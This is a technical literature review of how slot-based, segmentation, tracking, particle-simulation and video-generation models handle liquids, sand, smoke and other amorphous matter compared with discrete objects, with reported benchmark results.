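Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SlotPi*, tried to extend slots to fluids. SlotPi takes slots from another model and predicts what they will contain next. One part of it imitates Hamilton's equations, which describe how a physical system moves when it conserves energy. For all the slots together, the network calculates "coordinates" Q, "momenta" P and a total energy H, then takes a small step forward in time:

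next Q = Q + (∂H/∂P) Δt

next P = P − (∂H/∂Q) Δt

A second part accounts for effects these equations leave out, such as friction, and the model adds the two predictions together. Q and P are learned vectors, so they don't necessarily correspond to the position and momentum of anything in the scene.

The first test of SlotPi used a simulated fluid with no objects in it. The data came from 40 simulations of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, on a 64-by-64 grid, with 30 for training and 10 for testing. The baselines were the Fourier Neural Operator, a network designed for equations of this kind, and U-Net, an image network that works at several scales. In the table, lower errors are better, and the last column measures how long the predictions stay close to the simulation.

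| Model | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error | Time before predictions drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier Neural Operator | 0.831 | 0.636 | 2.7 seconds |
| U-Net | 0.439 | 0.322 | 7.5 seconds |
| SlotPi | 0.282 | 0.189 | 9.0 seconds |

SlotPi is clearly the best predictor here, but its slots represent fixed regions of the frame rather than objects. Wan and colleagues considered storing the fluid in all of the slots or only in the background slots, but they didn't use Slot Attention for this test. They cut each frame into 1,024 squares, each two grid points wide and two high, and treated every square as a slot, so the fluid flows from one slot to another. Each slot uses 512 numbers to describe four grid points, so it isn't a compact summary.

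The result shows that SlotPi's prediction method can handle a fluid without finding any objects in it. The network might still represent eddies indirectly, in the way it combines information from different squares. Researchers could test this by checking whether squares in the same eddy influence one another more than squares the same distance apart in different eddies. They could also replace the 1,024 squares with a few slots that can move, and measure how much less accurate the predictions become.

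The second test did use Slot Attention. The team filmed wood, plastic and foam objects floating on lakes and in indoor containers, some with dyed water. They used 603 videos for training and 25 for validation. Each scene had three to five objects and the model had six slots, so a scene with five objects left only one slot for the water and everything else. The table compares the slots that an existing model extracted from the videos with the slots that three models predicted for later frames. SlotFormer and STATM are earlier slot-based predictors.

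| | FG-ARI | FG-mIoU | ARI with background included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots extracted from the videos | 96.6 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| SlotPi's predictions | 77.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 |
| STATM's predictions | 72.9 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| SlotFormer's predictions | 67.6 | 52.3 | 63.7 |

Only the last column takes the water into account. Its value of 90.4 for the extracted slots suggests that most of the water was grouped together, at least as part of the background, even though reflections and murky water made some scenes difficult. But a slot could cover the water accurately without containing any information about how it flows.

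The predictions don't settle this either. In one video, SlotPi correctly predicts that a yellow object pushed against the current will slow down and turn near a red one. The model may have inferred the current, or it may have learned how floating objects tend to move, given their recent paths and their distance from each other. All the objects were present from the first frame, so the model never had to predict how the water would move a new one. Dropping a cork into an empty part of the pond would be a better test, because a model could predict its drift only if it had some record of the flow there.

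The number of past frames SlotPi was given also mattered. When trained to predict 10 frames from 6, it treated slowly drifting objects as almost stationary. Training it to predict 15 frames from 10 gave better results.

A model can perform well without dividing a scene cleanly into objects, even when everything in the scene is solid. One encoder that Nazirjonov and colleagues tested broke objects into pieces and mixed them with the background, yet planning with it succeeded 74.7 percent of the time. Adding information about the agent's own position and an extra training task raised success to 85.3 percent. An encoder that separated objects much more cleanly reached 84.7 percent without either addition. If a model can plan well with a badly divided T-shaped block, accurate prediction of water is weak evidence that the model has divided the water sensibly.

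### Merging slots and setting the background apart

Several researchers have tried to relax the assumptions built into Slot Attention. *MetaSlot* (2025), for example, tries to remove the fixed number of slots. Chatzisavvas and colleagues start with plenty of slots and merge those that cover the same region. For two slots whose shares of patch n are p_n and q_n, they calculate

overlap = Σ p_n q_n / Σ (p_n + q_n − p_n q_n)

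and merge the pair with the greatest overlap if it exceeds a threshold, which they estimate from the overlaps seen in training. The new slot is an average of the old ones, weighted by how much of the image each covered. The program then recalculates the overlaps and repeats the process until no pair exceeds the threshold.

On Pascal VOC, merging slots raised one version of mean best overlap from 51.2 to 55.3. Switching off the surplus slots without averaging their contents produced almost no gain, so combining their information seems to matter.

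Merging overlapping slots should help only in some cases where two slots share the same stretch of sky. If each slot has half of every patch, their overlap is 0.25/0.75, or one third. If one has the left half of the sky and the other has the right half, their overlap is zero and they will never merge. If seven slots share every patch equally, each pair has an overlap of only 1/13, which could easily fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would be risky because those seven slots may also contain the objects in the scene, which would then be lumped together.

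Merging can remove duplicate slots, but it can't divide a slot that covers the water in two glasses. It also doesn't represent two puddles running together, because it compares slots within a single image.

Representing the background separately seems a more direct solution. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) adds a background variable to the usual slots. The model learns this variable once and uses it at every moment, so the ordinary slots don't have to describe a floor, a wall or the visible parts of the robot's own body. But because the variable never changes, it can at best store the average appearance of the sea, which leaves the moving waves to the object slots. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) uses a separate "register token" to capture the background and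 style of an image. This keeps them out of the object slots, but it still puts water, walls and lighting in one category.

Slot-JEPA's design may suit stuff better, although its developers built it for planning robot movements. It keeps the contents of each slot fixed during a prediction and changes only the masks. A slot for water could therefore keep the same description of how water looks while its mask spreads, divides or joins up. When the model compares two masks, it allows some of the area to appear or vanish with a penalty, which would help with water that runs out of sight. Such a slot works rather like a mass noun, since it can apply to any amount in any number of places. But it doesn't distinguish separate portions. If someone pours the water into two glasses, one slot can cover both, but nothing in the slot records that there are now two portions.

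### Interaction asymmetry

All these remedies change the model without explaining why a scene should have a correct division. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes as an explanation that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. In the paper's example, the front half of a car can't move away from the back half without destroying the car, but the whole car can move without changing the street.

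To make this precise, they imagine a function f that turns a list of hidden variables z into an image. The variables come in groups, one for each concept. Two variables have no interaction if they never affect the same pixel. They have at most first-order interaction if they can affect the same pixel but neither changes the effect of the other:

∂²f / ∂z_i ∂z_j = 0

If a pixel's brightness is a + b, increasing a adds the same amount whatever b is. If the brightness is a × b, the effect of a depends on b, and the interaction is second-order. Higher-order interactions are defined in the same way, using higher derivatives.

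The formal assumption is that, for some number n, variables from different concepts interact at most at order n, but however one concept is split in two, its parts have an interaction of order n + 1. The second condition must hold for every possible state of the scene.

Brady and colleagues prove that, given this assumption and some technical conditions, a model will find the true concepts if it reconstructs images reversibly and its slots have at most nth-order interaction. It may number the slots or encode their contents differently. The idea behind the proof is that a model that split a car between two slots would need a more complex interaction between them than the limit allows. They also prove that such a model will handle new combinations of familiar concepts. The proofs cover n = 0, 1 and 2.

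The team tested a model based on this theory only on computer-generated images of simple solid shapes. The model separated the shapes about as well as Slot Attention did. It also reproduced the reflections of one object in another, which models that decode each slot separately failed to do. Reproducing reflections would matter for water, whose surface can reflect its surroundings.

A liquid meets the theory's conditions in some situations but not in others. Coloured water in a clear glass can be described by its level and its colour. A pixel near the waterline shows the colour only if the water reaches that high, so its brightness depends on the colour multiplied by a function of the level. This is a second-order interaction, so the theory can't split the water into a "level" concept and a "colour" concept when n is 1. But sliding the glass along the table also moves the waterline, so the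 glass's position interacts with the water's level in the same way. The theory then treats the glass and its contents as one concept, much as people speak of "a glass of water". A similar problem arises with solid bodies when one hides part of another.

Pouring is harder to handle. Suppose someone pours half the water into a second glass, and we ignore the glasses themselves. If one variable sets the colour of both portions, it interacts with both water levels, so the two portions count as one concept even though no water connects them. If someone then adds dye to one glass, the description needs two colour variables, each interacting only with its own level. There are now two concepts, which is also the number Doubrovinski's method gives.

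However, the theorem requires the same list of variables before and after the pour. If the list always includes a colour for the water in the second glass, that variable has no effect on the image while the glass is empty. A model can't recover it from the image, which violates the requirement that the process be reversible. A completely hidden solid object causes the same failure, but with liquids it happens whenever a new portion forms.

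Sand fails for another reason. If the description lists the position and colour of every grain, each visible grain affects mainly its own pixels, so the heap can be divided into grains with almost no interaction between them. The grains push on one another, but those forces don't count under the theory, which concerns only how variables interact in producing the image. With a shorter description, using one variable for the heap's height and another for its colour, the heap could count as one object. Whether it does therefore depends on the variables chosen to describe it.

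These failures don't prove that slot models can't learn about liquids and sand, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for success. The choice of n can also change whether two things count as separate concepts. If a thin film of water only adds a glint to the brightness of the table beneath it, the film and the table affect the same pixels but don't alter each other's effects. They then belong to one concept if n = 0, but can be two if n = 1.

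## How well do segmentation and tracking systems find liquids and things that change state?

Slot-based models learn to divide an image without being shown how. Most other segmentation and tracking systems learn from outlines people drew, so what they can represent depends on the annotators' rules, which usually treat things and stuff differently.

### Two puddles that join

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "cup" or "water". Two cups side by side get the same label, so the labels don't show how many cups there are. Instance segmentation gives each cup its own mask but usually leaves out sky, ground and water. Panoptic segmentation combines the two by giving every pixel a class and adding a number to pixels that belong to things such as cups, so a pixel might be labelled "cup, number 2" or just "water".

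Suppose a puddle that covers 300 pixels runs into one that covers 200. Stuff labels mark 500 pixels as water both before and after the puddles join, so a system that outputs only these labels can't report that two puddles became one. The system could also count connected patches of water, but then a chair leg in front of a puddle could split it into two patches.

Numbering each puddle as a separate thing doesn't solve the problem. Each pixel can have only one number, so when the puddles join, someone has to choose a number for the combined water. If it keeps puddle 1's number, puddle 1 seems to grow to 500 pixels while puddle 2 vanishes. If it gets a new number, both puddles seem to vanish and a third appears. The cloud-tracking programs faced the same choice. According to *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (2026), methods that follow everything in a video treat splits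 and merges as the appearance of new objects.

### Finding a liquid and naming it

Even without splits and merges, liquids are hard to segment because they take the shape of their container and are often transparent or reflective. To measure how hard, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Segment Liquids in Real-world Images*, built LQDS, a dataset of 5,000 photographs, 4,200 for training and 800 for testing. Annotators labelled every pixel of liquid as one of 14 classes, such as water, wine, juice, tea and honey, and left glass walls, straws and spoons unlabelled. They did not number separate bodies of liquid, so two glasses of wine in one picture have the same label.

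The team retrained 17 existing segmentation methods on LQDS and compared them with their own model, LQDM. The main score was mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions. The existing methods scored between 19 and 52 percent, and LQDM scored 59.

LQDM has an extra branch that learns to find the edges of liquids, on the theory that colour and texture change more sharply there. But the edge-finding parts account for less than half of its lead over the best existing method. Switching to a different pretrained image network raised the score from 52.0 to 56.5 percent, and adding the edge branch and its connections then raised it to 59.3 percent.

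SAM 3, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever matches a text prompt, reached an overlap of only 16 percent. Li and colleagues prompted it with the class names and did not train it on LQDS. Some of those names, such as "medical" and "miscellaneous", hardly describe what a liquid looks like.

Each of these scores depends both on how well a model finds the edges of a liquid and on whether it labels the liquid correctly. Suppose the test pictures contain 1,000 pixels of wine and 1,000 of juice, and a model outlines both perfectly but labels everything juice. Its overlap is zero for wine and 50 percent for juice (1,000 shared pixels out of 2,000), so its average is 25 percent.

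The results for individual liquids suggest that naming the liquid is a large part of the difficulty. LQDM scored 76 percent on water and 75 on coffee, but 36 on wine and 16 on tea. No method got above 22 percent on tea, yet LQDM scored 79 percent on boba, which is usually tea with tapioca pearls. The edge of a cup of tea is unlikely to be so much harder to find than the edge of a cup of coffee, so the models probably often label tea as something else. Merging the 14 classes into a single "liquid" class and rescoring the same predictions would show how much of the error comes from naming.

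*SplashSplat* (2026), which reconstructs splashes in 3D from video, suggests SAM 3 finds liquids much better than the 16 percent figure indicates. Annotators corrected SAM 3's outlines of splashing liquid in 20 scenes, and the average overlap between the original and corrected outlines was 77 percent. The median was 97 percent, because most outlines needed almost no change. These figures probably overstate SAM 3's accuracy, since people who start from a model's outline tend to leave small errors uncorrected.

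The average for a single scene ranged from 36 to 96 percent, and the worst results were for dyed liquid seen through glass. There, SAM 3 found the falling stream but almost none of the standing water below it, even though the two are connected and so count as one body under Spelke's rule of connected paths.

### Liquid in a tilting container

Many tasks require the shape and volume of a liquid as well as its outline. A laboratory robot measuring out a reagent, for example, has to tilt the flask, which changes the liquid's shape. *Phys-Liquid* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates this for 20 transparent containers using the Navier–Stokes equations. It has 100 sequences of 81 frames, in which a container tilts by up to 80 degrees, and each frame is rendered from six directions. The dataset contains 97,200 images, including a matching mask of the liquid for each picture.

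The team also built a system that estimates a liquid's three-dimensional shape from one picture. It outlines the liquid, predicts the outline from six sides, builds a solid shape from those outlines, and scales it to its real size. After the system was trained on the simulations, its predicted outlines overlapped the correct ones by 90 percent on average. The final shapes overlapped the correct ones by only 47 percent in volume, though the overlap was just 12 percent for an earlier method designed for liquids. Giving the system a perfect first outline raised the overlap only to 55 percent, so most of the error came from later steps.

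The volume overlap was 39 percent on photographs of real flasks, but the liquid in them wasn't moving. The system also estimates each frame separately, so its volume estimate can change as a closed flask tilts, even though the actual volume doesn't. A system that kept the volume constant across frames could correct some of its errors.

### Broken eggs and chopped onions

Other benchmarks test whether a system can follow something that breaks or changes state. Someone marks the target in the first frame of a video, and the system has to outline it in every later frame. *Breaking the "Object" in Video Object Segmentation* (Tokmakov, Li and Gaidon, 2022) introduced VOST, the first large benchmark for this. It has 713 clips of people cutting, peeling, breaking and moulding things, mostly filmed with head-mounted cameras.

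The annotators decided that when a target splits, everything that comes from the marked region keeps its identity, so a chopped onion is still one item, and a yolk keeps the identity of its egg. This rule follows the material, whether or not it stays together. It applies to any number of splits, but it doesn't work when two targets mix. If the whites of several eggs run together in a bowl, nobody can tell which part came from which egg. The annotators marked such regions "Ignore", and Tokmakov and colleagues left them out of both training and scoring. Two puddles that joined would presumably be treated the same way, so how a system handled them wouldn't affect its score.

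AOT, the best existing method tested on VOST, had an average overlap of 49 percent, which fell to 36 percent in the last quarter of each video, when the change is mostly complete. On DAVIS, an older benchmark of things that move and bend but don't break, AOT scored 82 percent overall and 80 percent in the last quarter. The length of the videos made little difference. When a VOST video had several targets, which usually looked alike, AOT's score in the last quarter fell to 27 percent.

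These methods mainly search each new frame for patches that look like the target did before, which helps little once a red apple has become a heap of white pieces. More training data would improve results only slowly. Tokmakov and colleagues estimated that an improved version of AOT would need at least 30,000 labelled videos of such changes to score 80 percent on the last quarter of each video.

### Melting, pouring and evaporating

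VOST mostly shows people cutting up solid things. *M3-VOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 479 videos that also include liquids, smoke and changes of state, such as melting ice, pouring tea and boiling water. The table shows the average overlap of six methods for each kind of change. ReVOS is the team's own method.

| Method | Solid stays solid | Liquid stays liquid | Gas or mist stays gas or mist | One state becomes another |
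|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAOT | 71.6 | 72.1 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| XMem | 70.9 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| RMem with DeAOT | 74.5 | 71.3 | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| SAM 2 | 64.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| Cutie | 72.3 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 77.5 |
| ReVOS | 73.0 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |

All six methods did worse on solids than on either smoke and mist or changes of state, and four also did worse on solids than on liquids. This is surprising because solids should have been the easiest if stuff were simply harder to follow than things.

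One reason is that "solid" here includes things that shatter, as well as sand and rice, which Chen and colleagues class as solids made of particles. The first column therefore contains some of the hardest cases for cohesion, along with jigsaw puzzles, where the methods confuse one piece with another. Drifting smoke may be easier because there is often only one patch of it. The videos in each group also differ in other ways, such as target size, and small targets are harder to outline.

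The smoke outlines used to score these methods also depend partly on the annotator's choices. The annotators' software could not outline smoke, vapour and splashes well, so Chen and colleagues added a tool based on colour. The annotator clicks on a pixel of smoke and sets a tolerance, and the tool selects every pixel whose hue, saturation and brightness are close enough. A higher tolerance makes the smoke region bigger, just as a lower optical-depth threshold makes a cloud bigger.

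Average overlap can also hide missing drops and fragments, because they cover so few pixels. Chen and colleagues calculated a second score by matching each connected piece of the target separately and giving all pieces equal weight. Across the whole benchmark, ReVOS's score fell from 75.6 to 65.2 when measured this way. The methods tend to lose poured tea as it flows into the cup, and they also confuse the tea with the transparent teapot.

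Things usually become more disordered as they change, as when a cup breaks into pieces, so a video is easier to follow backwards if the final positions are known. ReVOS uses this by first tracking the target forwards with Cutie. It then slightly enlarges the latest outline to recover lost parts, tracks backwards through the preceding frames, and combines the two results. This raised Cutie's overlap by one point over the whole video and by about two points in the last quarter.

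### Recovering the missing pieces

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, found that trackers lose parts of the target more often than they follow the wrong thing. On the VOST benchmark, more than 70 percent of the pixels that SAM 2.1 assigned to the target were correct, but it found only 54.5 percent of the target's pixels.

Their system, TubeletGraph, looks for those pieces. It divides the first frame into regions, tracks all of them, and starts a new track whenever an untracked region appears. It adds the new region to the target if it is close to where the target was and seems to be the same kind of thing. When someone pulls a sheet of foil out of its box, the system includes the foil and leaves out the hands holding it. TubeletGraph found 63.8 percent of the target's pixels, but it also included a few more wrong ones.

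The table compares it with three other trackers. Each cell shows the average overlap for the whole video and then for the last quarter.

| Method | VOST | M3-VOS | DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMem | 36.1, 24.7 | 69.7, 60.1 | 82.9, 81.0 |
| ReVOS | 41.0, 25.3 | 75.6, 66.5 | 86.0, 84.8 |
| SAM 2.1 | 48.4, 32.4 | 71.3, 59.3 | 85.7, 83.0 |
| TubeletGraph | 51.0, 36.9 | 74.2, 64.4 | 85.6, 82.5 |

TubeletGraph has the best VOST score here, but the improved AOT had already reached 52.3 and 40.1 in 2022. However, AOT was trained on VOST's videos, while TubeletGraph used them only to set two thresholds. All four methods score far higher on M3-VOS than on VOST, but the camera moves much less in M3-VOS, so this doesn't show that melting is easier to follow than chopping.

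For each change, TubeletGraph also records the tracks before it, the tracks after it, and a short description written by a language model. Unlike panoptic labels, this format could show that two puddles became one, with two tracks before the change and one after. But TubeletGraph detects a change only when it recovers a new piece of the target, and no new piece appears when puddles join. It is unreliable even for the changes it was built to detect. Of 108 changes that Sun and colleagues labelled in VOST, it found 13 at the right time with all the resulting pieces, and described only seven of those correctly.

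Later work addresses some of these limits. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* extends the method to parts that come together and no longer requires someone to mark a target first. *Efficient Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2026) tries to reduce the original method's processing time, which was about seven seconds per frame.

### What moves together when pushed

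The Spelke segments of Venkatesh and colleagues avoid the names and categories behind most labels and rely on what moves together after a push. Their model, SpelkeNet, learned from internet videos to predict how each part of a picture will move. To find a segment, it applies an imaginary push at one point, in several directions, and predicts the motion everywhere else. For each pixel u it then calculates

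score(u) = average over pushes of (push · predicted motion at u).

The score is high where the predicted motion is large and in the same direction as the push. An automatic threshold then separates the pixels in the segment from the rest.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared SpelkeNet with SAM 2 on SpelkeBench, their set of 500 images. When the models received a point on each object, SpelkeNet's segments overlapped the correct ones by 68 percent on average, compared with 62 percent for SAM 2. When the models had to find all the objects unaided, SAM 2 had the higher overlap, 68 percent to 57, but it produced many more segments that matched no object.

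SpelkeBench doesn't show whether the method works on stuff, because it leaves stuff out. Venkatesh and colleagues don't mention liquids or sand among the regions that remain. Coffee in a mug could still be inside a correct segment, since it moves when someone pushes the mug, but a coffee spill would probably not be in the test. The test doesn't score cloth separately, although the team did look at how the model responds to it. When they pushed a laptop or a cardboard box, the model predicted that all of it was about equally likely to move. With cloth and plastic covers, the motion it predicted was often concentrated near the push.

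This suggests that the scores before the threshold contain information that a yes-or-no segment discards. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the approach, recommends estimating how strongly each pair of points tends to move together, and notes that this can vary between scenes. Two drops of water in a sealed bottle move together when someone slides the bottle across a table, but may separate when someone pours the water out. Testing this idea would require correct answers that also come in degrees, such as how far a push spreads through water, honey and half-set jelly. SpelkeBench's correct answers are instead masks with a definite inside and outside.

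## What do models that predict motion use in place of objects?

A system that outlines or tracks things has to decide which pixels belong together, but one that only predicts what happens next can often skip that decision. Particle models represent matter as many interacting points and predict how each point will move. Most video generators produce new frames without a built-in list of the objects in the scene.

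### Points that exchange messages

Two projects established the usual design for learned particle models. *Learning Particle Dynamics for Manipulating Rigid Bodies, Deformable Objects, and Fluids* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DPI-Net, and *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Graph Network-based Simulators, or GNS. Both systems represent matter as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, with one node for each particle.

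In GNS, each point starts with its velocities over the last five time steps and a label for its material, such as water, sand or rigid. The model links every pair of points closer together than a fixed radius. A learned function f then computes a message for each link, and a second function g uses the messages to update each point. In simplified form:

m_ij = f(h_i, h_j, d_ij)

new h_i = h_i + g(h_i, Σ_j m_ij)

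Here h_i is a vector that describes point i, and d_ij is the displacement between points i and j. After one round of messages, a point has information only about its direct neighbours. GNS uses ten rounds, so a push can affect points up to ten links away within a single time step. Finally, the model converts each vector into an acceleration a_i and moves the point:

new velocity = old velocity + a_i Δt

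new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

The model then recomputes the links from the new positions and repeats the process. It learns f and g by comparing its accelerations with those in conventional simulations.

No step in this process depends on how many bodies there are. In one of DPI-Net's tests, two drops of 64 and 125 particles fall, collide and merge. A tracking system would have to choose a number for the combined drop, but DPI-Net has 189 particles before and after the merger and keeps no record that two drops became one. Counting the clusters of linked particles could recover the merger, but the count would depend on the link radius, much as the number of clouds depends on the optical-depth threshold.

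### Extra structure for rigid bodies

DPI-Net models liquids using only links between neighbouring particles, because a liquid's density depends on what is close by. Rigid bodies are harder because pushing one end of a brick has to move the far end too, and DPI-Net passes messages across only two links in each time step. Li and colleagues therefore divided each rigid body into clusters and gave each cluster an extra "root" particle. Messages pass from the ordinary particles to the roots, between the roots, and back down. DPI-Net then averages the results and predicts one rotation and one shift for the whole body, so a rigid body can't bend or break. Soft bodies also have roots, but their particles move separately, and the model stores the resting position each particle tends to return to.

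The table shows DPI-Net's errors with and without the roots. HRN is an earlier model that keeps the same links throughout.

| | Shaken water | Water hitting a rigid cube | A squeezed lump of "sticky rice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRN | 3.58 | 3.62 | 0.17 |
| DPI-Net without roots | 1.89 | 2.64 | 0.29 |
| DPI-Net | 1.89 | 2.03 | 0.13 |

Permanent links made predictions much worse for water, whose particles keep changing neighbours, but little or no worse for the lump of rice, which stays in one piece. Spelke's cohesion principle describes this difference. DPI-Net also did better in the cube scene when it used separate functions to predict the motion of liquids and rigid bodies. Li and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since there are only a few states of matter and they behave very differently.

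GNS learned to predict the same scene without roots, which weakens the support they seemed to give to the view that things and stuff are two kinds. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues only labelled the cube's particles as rigid, and the cube kept its shape. They suggest that GNS didn't need roots because it uses relative instead of absolute positions, and because they added noise to the velocities during training so that it would learn to cope with its own small errors. So the roots made learning easier for one model, but they weren't essential for predicting how a solid moves.

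GNS still depends on a person to label which particles are rigid, and the label doesn't identify the body a particle belongs to. If two cubes touched, the model would have to infer from the particles' recent motion which ones go together. This scene had only one cube, so it didn't test this.

### Water, sand and goop

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used the same model design and settings for water, sand and "goop", a thick material that keeps its dents. They also trained a single network on all three at once. In those scenes, sand and goop sometimes formed temporary barriers that the water flowed around, much as it would flow around a rock.

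The next table gives the results for two-dimensional scenes. Its last column shows the typical error in each coordinate as a share of the container's width, calculated from the error over the whole run.

| | Steps in the run | Error after one step (billionths) | Typical error over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1,000 | 2.8 | 13% |
| Sand | 320 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Goop | 400 | 2.9 | 4% |

Sand was the hardest to predict one step ahead, and water was the hardest over a whole run. But the water runs were about three times as long as the sand runs, and small errors grow quickly in splashing water. The error measure also compares each particle with its counterpart in the correct simulation, so the error goes up if two water particles swap places, even though the water looks the same.

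In another experiment, the team varied the friction angle of a granular material, which determines how steep a slope it can hold. At 0 degrees it flowed like a liquid, at 45 it behaved like sand, and above 60 like gravel. One network learned the whole range. A network trained without angles from 30 to 55 degrees still predicted accurately within that range. If the material's behaviour had changed abruptly there, the network would probably have put the change in the wrong place. This is good evidence of a gradual transition from one kind of stuff to another, but not from stuff to an object, because gravel doesn't hold together either.

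### How many points does a pile need?

A particle in these models need not correspond to a grain. A model can represent a pile of hundreds of corn kernels with 20 particles or 100. Most models use a fixed number throughout a task. *Dynamic-Resolution Model Learning for Object Pile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot system that chooses a new number before every push.

The robot's camera points down at a table and measures both depth and colour. Software separates the pile from the table and selects points on the pile's visible surface, each time choosing the point farthest from its nearest already selected point. Suppose five pieces lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 centimetres. If the software starts with the piece at 0, it next selects the piece at 10, then the one at 3. Even a very small sample therefore includes the stray piece.

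A graph network similar to DPI-Net predicts how the points will move when the robot pushes them. The same network works with any number of points. To plan, the system starts with several random sequences of pushes, predicts their results with the network, and repeatedly adjusts the pushes to bring the predicted pile closer to its target. The robot carries out only the first push of the best sequence. Then it looks at the pile again, chooses a new number of points and makes a new plan.

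To teach the system how many points to use, Wang and colleagues generated many pairs of starting piles and targets. For each pair, a search program looked for the number of points, ω, that minimized

c⁺(ω) = c\*(ω) + R(ω)

where c\* measures how far the pile would still be from its target after the best plan found in a fixed amount of computing time, and R is a penalty for using too many points. The time limit matters because predictions with more points take longer, leaving less time to improve the plan. A second network then learned to predict the best number from the camera's view and the target, so the robot doesn't have to run the search itself.

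The best number of points depended on both the target shape and the state of the pile. Starting from the same scattered pieces, the robot needed only a few points to form a plain circle but more to form a complicated shape. For a given target, a few points were enough while the pieces were widely scattered, because pushing in any stray piece would help. Once most of the pieces were in place, the robot needed more points to find the remaining errors.

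Wang and colleagues tested the system on three tasks:

- gathering pieces into a round area;
- spreading them into a complicated shape, such as a letter;
- moving two piles to separate places without mixing them.

The team compared the adaptive system with versions that used a fixed number of points in simulations of the first two tasks. A trial counted as a success if the final arrangement was close enough to the target. The adaptive system almost always had the highest success rate, however close the match had to be. The real robot also gathered almonds, granola and M&M's, and made the letters J, T and U from pieces of carrot and almonds. It could also sort coffee beans from candy, using a separate program to plan the route.

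In a real-world test with corn, fixed versions with 75 and 100 points couldn't find a good plan in the time available. The best fixed version, with 25 points, ended up about as close to the target as the adaptive system but took longer to get there.

The experiment shows that a useful description of a pile can vary in detail, but it supports the graded view less than it first seems to. The best description of the same pile changed with the target, which fits better with the view that purposes decide. The best number of points probably also depends on the computer, since a faster one could use more points in the same time.

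The number of points doesn't measure objecthood, though. This system would come closest to treating a pile as one object if it used a single point, but a single point can't represent how scattered the pieces are. The target also doesn't change how corn kernels push against one another, only how much of that detail is worth calculating. People may leave out detail in a similar way, since a simulation with only about 50 particles matched their predictions about poured liquids better than a more accurate one did.

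### Learning which particles stick together

The Discrete Element Learner, or DEL, comes closer to measuring cohesion. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *DEL*, combined a graph network with an older engineering method that calculates the forces between particles. The method starts from how far two particles overlap:

overlap = r_i + r_j − distance between their centres

where r_i and r_j are the particles' radii. DEL learns two main forces from this number. The contact force pushes colliding particles apart. The bond force can push or pull, and it acts only between particles of the same object. DEL learns both by watching simulated scenes from four camera angles, predicting how the particles will move, and comparing pictures of its predictions with the recorded images.

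The team plotted the forces that DEL had learned. In rigid bodies, even a tiny displacement produced strong resistance. In sand and water, the bond forces were very small. In plastic materials, the bond force fell to nearly zero at some point, which lets the material change shape permanently. Rigid and elastic bodies lost their shape when the team removed the bond force or used one function for both forces.

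The team could also give the particles of one material the rules learned for another. In one scene, a ring of sand met an elastic toy duck. When the sand particles were given elastic rules, the ring behaved like an elastic body. The same starting arrangement of particles can therefore act as a thing or as stuff, depending on the rules for how they interact.

This fits the graded view well, because bond strength can take any value. But DEL learned each material separately, under its own label, so the experiment doesn't show how real materials are spread along the scale. DEL also doesn't discover objects, because its input must specify which particles belong to the same object.

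Wang, Sun and colleagues also made a two-dimensional plot of the vectors that DEL uses to describe particles, in a scene with rigid bodies and two kinds of elastic body. The vectors for rigid particles formed a tighter cluster than those for elastic ones. They attribute this to rigid particles strongly resisting deformation wherever they sit in the body. The tighter cluster is weak evidence that the network learned about rigidity on its own, because the material label was one of its inputs and this type of plot, called t-SNE, often distorts how tight clusters are.

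DEL's predictions for non-Newtonian fluids were far off because it assumes that a material's properties stay the same throughout training. These fluids' resistance to flow changes with the force on them. A mixture of cornflour and water, for example, runs through the fingers but resists a punch. Such fluids are among the best examples of matter that is more like an object under some forces than under others. The team also considers DEL unsuitable for smoke, which would require a vast number of tiny particles and calculations about heat.

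More recent work on soft objects assumes from the start that the parts of an object are bonded together. *Learning Equivariant Neural-Augmented Object Dynamics from Few Interactions* (Orozco, Kusnur and colleagues, 2026) represents each object as points joined by springs and uses a graph network to guide the spring model's predictions. With only a small amount of real-world data, the system predicted the motion of rope, cloth, stuffed animals and rigid objects better than earlier methods, and robots used it to move and turn them. It represents cloth and rigid objects in the same way, and the brain-imaging results also grouped them together. Springs would suit pouring sand poorly, because its grains keep changing neighbours.

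### Video models and real experiments

Particle models need a person or another program to provide the particles. Video generators start from images, so they have to learn whatever they use in place of objects. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test video generators on physics. They filmed 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes and poured liquids, from three angles. A model is given the start of a video and has to generate the next five seconds.

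The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one, mainly by comparing where, when and how much things move. The team filmed every experiment twice, because identical set-ups never turn out exactly the same. A score of 100 means a model matches the real video as well as the second real recording does.

The best model in 2025, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real ones. Sora lost points partly because it often cut to a new camera angle. Some mistakes were more basic. When a burning match went into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear, and the match lit it.

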